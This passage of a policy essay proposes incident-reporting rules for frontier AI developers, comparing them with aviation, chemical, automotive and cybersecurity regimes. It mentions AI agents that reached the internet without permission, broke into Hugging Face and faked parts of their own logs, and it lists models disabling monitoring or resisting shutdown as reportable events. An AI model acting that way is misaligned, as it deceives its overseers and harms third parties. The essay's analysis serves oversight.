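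xAI came closer on free speech. The judge thought the law probably regulated commercial speech, because it helps customers choose between AI products, so the state had to meet only an intermediate standard. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this argument, but an injunction requires a likelihood of success. X had won its challenge to AB 587 partly because that law made companies report opinions on contested political questions, whereas the contents of a dataset are mostly facts.

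xAI appealed, and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that the institute filed in support of a relaxed standard for such laws. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The same trade-secret argument would probably be weaker against SB 53's incident reports. AB 2013 makes companies publish information that competitors can read, whereas incident reports go to the state in confidence and need only a short statement of what happened. A law that made developers publish detailed accounts of incidents would be easier to challenge, but the March ruling suggests that a company would still have to identify the secrets it would be forced to reveal. Tesla, by contrast, has been able to withhold whole crash narratives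 without publicly justifying each omission.

### Innocent explanations

A firm that reports too little may have misunderstood its duty. Careful lawyers could disagree, for example, about what California means by "materially increased catastrophic risk". Kaplow and Shavell similarly note that a firm may not realize a chemical it uses is regulated.

An AI developer may also lack the facts when a report is due, since it may need weeks to reconstruct what hundreds of agents did. But that doesn't justify sending nothing if the rule lets the developer update its report later.

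Overlapping reporting duties make mistakes more likely. An attack by an AI model could be reportable in the EU but not in California, and New York's deadline will be much shorter than California's. A company may reasonably want one team of lawyers to check all its statements, since one authority can use a careless statement made to another as evidence.

Security is the best reason for withholding details from the public, because an account of how models broke into a system could help criminals repeat the attack. But regulators can often receive such details in confidence.

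### Telling error from evasion

The pattern of missing or late reports can help a regulator work out why a firm didn't report on time. Honda's omissions weren't concentrated in one model, which suggests poor record-keeping. The late reports on a glucose monitor all arrived in the month of its recall, which looks more like a decision to hold back bad news. However, a company may also search its files more thoroughly when it prepares a recall.

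What employees knew is more direct evidence. Cruise can't attribute its omission to a lack of information, because many of its staff already knew about the dragging. Philips' foam tests show that the company had the information, but they don't show that the people classifying complaints knew about it.

A firm's conduct after it discovers an error may be the best guide to its motives. TikTok told Ofcom about its own error, though it was slow to correct the figures, whereas Honda waited more than two years to investigate its omissions fully. X acknowledged a duty to answer eSafety before arguing in court that it had none, which suggests its lawyers developed the argument to avoid the penalty.

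Even an honest error can persist because the firm has little reason to fix it. Honda's software faults caused it to send too few reports, which saved work and attracted little attention. If the faults had caused it to report thousands of injuries that never happened, Honda would surely have noticed within a few months.

### Where the industries differ

A serious car crash usually leaves a wreck and a police report, and often leads to a lawsuit, so a carmaker can rarely hide it. But the carmaker can obscure the cause by choosing a vague component code or redacting the narrative.

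Drug companies can report a patient's death without accepting that their drug caused it, so they have less reason to avoid reporting. Most of the missing data is about reactions that doctors and patients never report to anyone. Device manufacturers have to judge whether a malfunction could kill someone, so they have more opportunity to decide that they don't have to report it.

Social media companies often dispute the reporting categories, since people disagree about what counts as hate speech or misinformation. This disagreement also gives them stronger constitutional arguments against reporting than a carmaker would have against reporting a crash.

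AI developers have unusually good records of their own incidents, but outsiders have very little information about them. An organization that detects an attack may not know which company's model carried it out, and outsiders may not notice when a model disables its own monitoring. They therefore probably have little chance of discovering an incident that stays inside the company. Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have voluntarily disclosed more than the law required, perhaps because they want the public and governments to trust them with more powerful models.

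## Which reporting designs could work for frontier AI developers

A frontier developer usually has logs of what its models did, so it can describe an incident in more detail than most carmakers or drug companies can. The law has to make the developer check those logs and report incidents before anyone gets hurt. The most promising approach is to require a short notice whenever a model gets past a safeguard, followed by a full report, and to let officials check both against the logs. Regulators of aviation, chemicals and cybersecurity have tried or planned most of these elements, but no AI law yet combines them.

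### A trigger that needs no harm

If developers have to report only deaths and enormous losses, the government will learn little that isn't already in the news. Arnold and Llerena would therefore require reports of model theft and loss of control even when these cause no damage. They would also require reports of unexpected events, events that show advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and events that reveal a failure of safety or security.

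*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* points out that nuclear operators already have to report many precursors of accidents, even when nothing came close to causing harm. For instance, if a reactor's protection system shuts it down unexpectedly, the operator must report the shutdown to the regulator even if the cause turns out not to be serious.

The obvious objection is that AI models do unexpected things all the time, and a developer could reasonably disagree with officials about which ones matter. The FDA's malfunction trigger for medical devices has a similar weakness, because the manufacturer has to predict whether a fault could seriously hurt someone. A list of observable events would leave less room for argument. It might include these:

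- a model uses a network, account or computer that it had no permission to use
- a model disables or alters its monitoring or its logs
- someone copies a model's weights without permission
- a model keeps running after staff have tried to stop it

Any list will miss some events, such as Anthropic's visa applications, which went through a form that anyone could use. Legislators could add a general category for other serious failures of control. Developers would then have to use their judgment again, but only for events the list doesn't cover.

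*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes instead that each developer write a "national security case" for a system before deploying it, and that events undermining the case be reportable. The definition of a reportable event would then fit each system, but the paper acknowledges that developers would have a reason to claim as little as possible. A regulator could set minimum claims, but that would nearly amount to writing a list of reportable events.

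### Models that nobody can buy yet

Frontier developers are usually the first users of their own models, and they sometimes remove safeguards to test what a model can do. Arnold and Llerena think the gap between internal and public models may grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research. A reporting duty that begins when a model goes on sale would not cover the period when the model may have the fewest safeguards.

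Developers can object that research consists largely of things going wrong. If researchers ask a model to hack a practice server and it succeeds, for example, a report would waste everyone's time. The rule could therefore cover only what goes beyond a test's planned limits. This would be clearer than SB 53's exemption for evaluations "designed to elicit" deception, provided that developers wrote down the limits before each test. Some would probably write very loose limits, so officials would need to be able to read them.

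### A short notice, then a full report

Engineers trying to contain a model shouldn't have to write a long report at the same time. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a developer could send a simple notice first, then provide details once it has dealt with the incident or when officials ask for them.

Congress chose a similar design for cyberattacks in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which covers sectors such as energy and health care. U.S. Code's *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022) contains the main steps:

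1. An organization reports a substantial incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. If it pays a ransom, it reports the payment within 24 hours.
2. It preserves the relevant data, and updates its report whenever it learns something substantially new, until it has resolved the incident.
3. CISA passes the report to other federal agencies within 24 hours.
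4. If an organization doesn't report, CISA can ask it what happened. After 72 hours without an adequate answer, U.S. Code allows CISA to issue a subpoena.

The law also protects organizations that report, since nobody can sue them merely for filing or use the report as evidence against them in court. But CISA can pass what it learns from a subpoena to prosecutors and other regulators, so keeping quiet is riskier than reporting, at least if CISA can learn of the attack some other way.

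None of this can be judged yet, because mandatory reporting hasn't started. CISA proposed a detailed rule in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. Companies had complained that the proposed definition would flood the agency with low-impact reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), and CISA scheduled another round of public meetings for the spring of 2026. The final rule went to the White House on October 1. It was still there on November 10, when Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA.

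Copying CIRCIA would not be enough for AI. The law excludes events that "imminently, but not actually" endanger a computer system, so it leaves out many near misses. It also requires the victim of an attack to report it, not the company whose model carried it out. If the final rule covers companies like Hugging Face, Hugging Face might have had to report the July breach, but OpenAI would not have had to report what its models did to somebody else.

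### When the clock should start

If the reporting clock starts only when a firm is certain, the firm gains time by investigating slowly. GM, for example, put off deciding that the ignition switch was a safety defect.

US chemical law has a lower standard. Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company must immediately tell the EPA about information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical poses a substantial risk. The EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) criticized some companies for still avoiding this requirement. For example, they would find tumors in test animals, then assess the wider evidence and wrongly conclude that the finding didn't matter. The EPA wanted companies to immediately consider reporting such results, without further evaluation.

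The reporting period for an AI developer could start when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that one of the listed events has happened. This will produce false alarms, but a developer can easily withdraw a mistaken notice, and the law can provide that a notice is not an admission of fault.

The reporting period should also start when anyone working on the model has grounds to suspect an incident, even if the company's leaders don't. Otherwise a company gets more time to report if its teams don't talk to each other. OpenAI's leaders, for example, didn't know in July how significant one team's observations in May had been.

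Deadlines can also vary with severity. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests a range from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest. But a developer may not know on the first day how severe an incident is, so it seems simpler to require the same brief notice for all incidents and vary the deadline for the full report.

### Logs and inspection

A reporting duty is of little use if the developer doesn't look for incidents or has deleted the evidence. Sidhu and colleagues want developers to preserve the technical context of an incident, such as what an agent did and which permissions it had, and the organizational context, such as who approved a change to a safeguard. They admit that logging users' activity raises privacy concerns, and that the memory systems of current AI agents may not allow investigators to trace what happened. Privacy is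 a much smaller problem in internal tests, which needn't involve customers, so a logging duty could reasonably start there.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tools that would let agents themselves collect information about incidents and file reports. This could help with harm that a developer can't see, such as harm an agent does on a customer's computers. Reports by agents would be a poor safeguard against agents like the ones that faked parts of their own logs in the Hugging Face breach.

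Inspectors can find what a firm left out of its reports, as they did at Roche. They could check a random sample of incidents instead of reading all the logs from thousands of agents, which developers may say is impossible. Suppose a developer has left out 10% of its reportable incidents. If an inspector picks 30 reportable incidents at random from the developer's internal security records and checks whether it reported each one, the chance of finding at least one omission is about 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰). A sample can't reveal incidents that the developer never recorded, so the duty to keep logs has to come first.

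### An independent investigator

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aircraft accident in the United States and major accidents in other kinds of transport. It establishes the probable cause and recommends changes, but it doesn't write safety rules or fine anyone. The Department of Transportation must answer its recommendations within 90 days but can reject them.

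Aircraft operators must notify the NTSB immediately of an accident or of certain serious incidents, and preserve the wreckage and records. After an accident, they have ten days to file a full report. The NTSB lets manufacturers and airlines take part in the technical work because they know the aircraft best, but it excludes their lawyers and writes the conclusions itself. Courts can't admit its final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to dispute its wording.

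*Beyond Training* (2026) describes the researcher Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU could greatly improve its AI incident rules by borrowing two of these principles, independent investigators and the separation of reporting from liability. OpenAI set the scope of the METR and Redwood inquiry, whereas an AI safety board would choose its own and could have started with the warning in May.

NTSB investigations often take a year or more, and a developer may have replaced the model by then. Interim findings would help, and the NTSB publishes preliminary reports, usually within about a month. A more serious problem is that many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that a board would investigate.

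### Leniency for those who come forward

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about the near miss.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of this failure. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can use it to report near misses and mistakes, including their own. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA's analysts remove identifying details from each report, add it to a public database and warn the industry about urgent hazards.

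A pilot who reports within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still record a violation. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots who had another violation in the previous five years.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert advice behind SB 53, discusses NASA's system as a precedent. That system would need changes for AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but only a few teams in the world could have written a report about a model escaping from a hacking test, so the reporter would be easier to identify. Pilots also have a reason to report because it can spare them a personal penalty. An AI researcher is more likely to fear losing their job, and a regulator's promise of leniency wouldn't protect them from that.

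The EPA's 1991 audit program is a better model for companies. It produced the 11,000 overdue chemical studies mentioned earlier. A company that signed up had to search its files and certify that the search was complete. The program was only a partial amnesty, because each company still paid $15,000 for each overdue study of effects on humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. The ordinary maximum fine was $25,000 a day, so a single study submitted a year late could in theory have cost over $9 million.

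The cap gave companies a reason to be thorough, because a company reached $1 million after 167 animal studies and owed nothing more for any further study. By contrast, once Honda's fine reached its cap, further omissions did not increase it.

The EPA also promised to pursue companies that didn't join the program, and it could impose full penalties on a participant that reviewed a reportable study and wrongly withheld it. The agency had to extend the program's deadline because some companies had so many records to review (EPA, 1991). According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, the agency has received more than 20,000 submissions under section 8(e) since 1977. If that total includes the overdue studies, about half came from this program.

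When a new AI reporting law takes effect, a state or federal authority could copy the EPA's offer by giving developers a few months to disclose past incidents for a small fixed fee. It would have to be a one-time offer, as the EPA's was, or developers might hold back reports until the next one.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests protecting firms from liability, or giving them "good faith" credits, when they voluntarily disclose near misses. This leniency should cover the failure to report but not the harm, as in the EPA's program, which settled only claims under the reporting rule. If a prompt report protected a developer from every claim, it could damage another company's systems and leave that company to pay for the losses.

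Leniency also works only if the full penalty is large. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is too small to make a large developer confess in exchange for a reduced fine, but the EU's 3% of turnover is probably enough.

### Victims, evaluators and whistleblowers

An authority that hears only from developers can't tell when they have left something out. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked by an AI agent before OpenAI knew whose agent it was. If Hugging Face had reported the attack to an authority, officials could have asked every frontier developer to search its logs for traffic to Hugging Face, which is practical because there are so few of them. A victim may not realize that an AI model was responsible, so the authority should accept reports from people who aren't sure.

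Evaluators could also report incidents, but developers may then show them less. A law guaranteeing evaluators' access could reduce this risk, because that access would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill.

Employees are often the only people who know that a report is missing. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample from public lists of well-known whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020. At least 90% were insiders, 57–67% faced retaliation, and 43–57% suffered career harm from whistleblowing. The ranges reflect cases with missing information. Half first reported to someone outside the organization, and more than 80% had reported to someone outside it by their last report.

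This sample contains only famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded, so it can't show what stopped others from coming forward. The share who reported anonymously, 13%, is probably too low because anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous. The sample also has only 30 people, so each one accounts for more than 3 percentage points.

Beri and Baker recommend anonymous reporting, bans on retaliation, enough staff to process tips, and a reward of perhaps 10–30% of the resulting penalty, as US financial regulators pay. Rewards may help although at least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have moral motives, because money also played a role in 27% of cases even though rewards were rarely available.

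A whistleblower reward would give employees little incentive to report under SB 53. At 10–30% of a $1 million penalty, it would be $100,000–$300,000, little compensation for ending a career at a frontier developer. If the EU paid the same share of a €600 million fine, the whistleblower would receive €60–180 million.

Protection from retaliation is more urgent. SB 53's main protections cover employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, so an engineer who discovers an incident by chance may not be covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. California should protect anyone who tells the authority about a possible incident, including contractors and outside evaluators. Otherwise, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety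 researchers might discourage employees from reporting.

### Keeping the definitions current

Some incidents that seem alarming in 2026 may be routine and well understood by 2028, and new kinds will appear. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have a narrow power to revise what developers must report. SB 53 gives OES no such power over its list of incidents, so only the Legislature can change the list.

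More than four and a half years after Congress passed CIRCIA, CISA still hadn't completed the rule that defines a reportable incident. NHTSA has been able to revise its crash-reporting order much more quickly. Because there are so few frontier developers, an AI regulator could likewise issue orders to named companies. The statute should include a definition of a reportable incident that applies as soon as the law takes effect, which the regulator could then adjust by order.

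An agency that can widen the definition of a reportable incident can usually narrow it too, as NHTSA did in 2025. A legislature could limit such narrowing by setting a minimum list of reportable incidents that the agency may add to but not shorten.

### What the public should see

Developers will say more in a report that their competitors and opponents can't read. But if everything stays secret, nobody outside the government can tell whether the system works. CIRCIA addresses both problems by having CISA receive the reports in confidence and publish anonymized findings every quarter. OES will publish only once a year.

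Anonymity has limited value with so few developers, because readers will often guess which one was involved. It might be better to publish the developer's name, the date and the type of event after a fixed delay, and to keep technical details confidential for longer. A developer that wanted to withhold more would have to justify each redaction.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of how governments regulate AI, includes a useful minimum test of whether the rules cover near misses and whether officials have published records of receiving or handling specific incidents since 2024. California would not clearly pass the second part, since OES has apparently published no such records.

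Published incident counts also need a denominator. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that there is no agreement on how to compare AI incident data over time. AI has no exact equivalent of miles driven, but the number of hours worked without supervision would be a reasonable start for AI agents. Suppose one developer reports 80 incidents in 40 million unsupervised hours and another reports 20 in 2 million. The first has four times as many incidents but a fifth of the rate, at 2 per million hours compared with 10.

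An hour of writing summaries isn't comparable to an hour of testing cyberattacks, so developers could report separate incident rates for each. The rates would still be a better guide to one developer's progress than to which developer is safest, because some developers would look harder for incidents than others.

### The Hugging Face breach under three designs

The table uses OpenAI's own timeline to estimate when an authority would have heard about the Hugging Face breach under different rules. It assumes that the OpenAI team first saw models on the internet on May 29, since the published date is only "late May". In the late case, nobody recognized those events as reportable. The models broke into Hugging Face on July 10–12.

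| Design | Early case: first report due | Late case: first report due | What the report would contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold, as in most of SB 53 | Never | Never | Nothing |
| Malfunction-style trigger, 15 days | June 13 | August 4 | A statement that models had reached the internet, or that they had attacked Hugging Face |
| Listed events, 72-hour notice, full report after 15 days, and inspection | June 1 | July 8 | A brief notice of unauthorized internet access, then causes, logs and similar events |

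With a **harm threshold**, the authority would have had to rely on the companies' public statements. It would have learned of the attack on July 16, of OpenAI's role on July 21 and of the May warning only on August 26.

A **malfunction-style trigger** could have produced a report almost four weeks before the break-in, but only if OpenAI had decided that another case of unauthorized internet access was likely to cause serious harm. It resumed testing soon after the July 5 security incident, which suggests that it didn't think so. In that case, the first report would have been about the attack itself and due two weeks after the public learned of it.

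**Staged reports with inspection** do better because OpenAI wouldn't have had to predict anything. Even if it had missed the significance of the May events, it would have had to file a notice by July 8 and a full report by July 20 on the July 5 incident, which apparently involved the same problem. After the notice, an inspector could have asked for earlier cases and might have found the May activity by the end of July, about a month before OpenAI disclosed it.

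It is much less certain that this would have prevented the breach. Two days is too short for an inspection, and even five weeks might not have been enough. OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem on July 5, and inspectors could have made the same mistake. The comparison also assumes that OpenAI would have complied.

The choice of trigger matters more here than the length of the deadline. In the early case, a 72-hour notice would have arrived only 12 days before a report with a 15-day deadline. In the late case, a trigger that didn't depend on OpenAI's prediction would have produced a notice almost four weeks sooner.

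### Objections to a broader duty

The number of reports would depend on how broadly the rule defines an incident. If ten developers each reported 80 incidents a year, about as many as OpenAI disclosed to California, the authority would receive 800 reports, far fewer than NHTSA expects under its crash order. A looser rule could produce far more. If a developer's agents carried out 10 million tasks a day and one in 100,000 got around some minor restriction, the developer would have to file 100 reports a day. Developers could report totals for minor events that keep recurring, as long as the totals come with a description of what went wrong, which many of the FDA's summary reports lack.

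A collection of reports on how AI models broke into computers would be very attractive to hackers, and a state agency may not be able to protect it. To limit this risk, the first notice could leave out technical detail, which it doesn't need, and inspectors could read the most sensitive logs at the developer's offices instead of copying them. The authority would still have to warn other companies quickly about a flaw that affects them.

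A developer that must report what its tests reveal may run fewer of them. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid a report by skipping the test. They would also let companies aggregate and anonymize some reports. These measures should protect the standard tests, but not the research that nobody thought to require, which is often how people discover new dangers. Leniency for prompt reports is the best available way to protect that research, though it would only partly work.

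California's reports go to OES, which mainly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. *Trust but Verify* lists how the state should triage AI incident information among the early choices that will shape its policy for years. One of the report's writers has since joined OES, but another has gone to Anthropic and one of the report's advisers to OpenAI, so the state is competing with the companies it oversees for a small group of experts. Arnold and Llerena think states will need outside auditors and should share what they learn with the federal government. A small team that reads every report and knows whom to contact would be a good start.

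New York, California and the EU will have different deadlines for reporting the same breach. This is a fairly minor problem because a developer can send all three the same notice by the earliest deadline. CIRCIA deals sensibly with the remaining conflicts by letting a report to another federal agency count for CISA if it contains similar information and the agencies have agreed to share it. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements.

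The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes California's transparency rules, New York's oversight office and Illinois's audits as parts of a seemingly coordinated set of state laws. The drawback is that all three states need to change their shared definition of a critical safety incident.

Congress could replace the state definitions with one of its own. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Goodwin's *Congress, State Lawmakers Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) describes the draft as building on the states' framework. It would require developers to report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and set rules for independent verifiers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would also restrict state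 AI laws for three years. It does not appear to have passed.

A single federal duty would be easier for developers to follow and would send reports to agencies that handle national security. But if Congress adopted a definition as narrow as California's and barred states from broadening theirs, developers could leave incidents like the Hugging Face breach unreported until the bar ended. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the states' most demanding AI proposals have generally failed, while modest ones that follow industry practice have become law. A requirement to report incidents even when they cause no harm may therefore be hard to pass, although OpenAI's request for a stronger California law suggests that at least one large developer would accept part of it.
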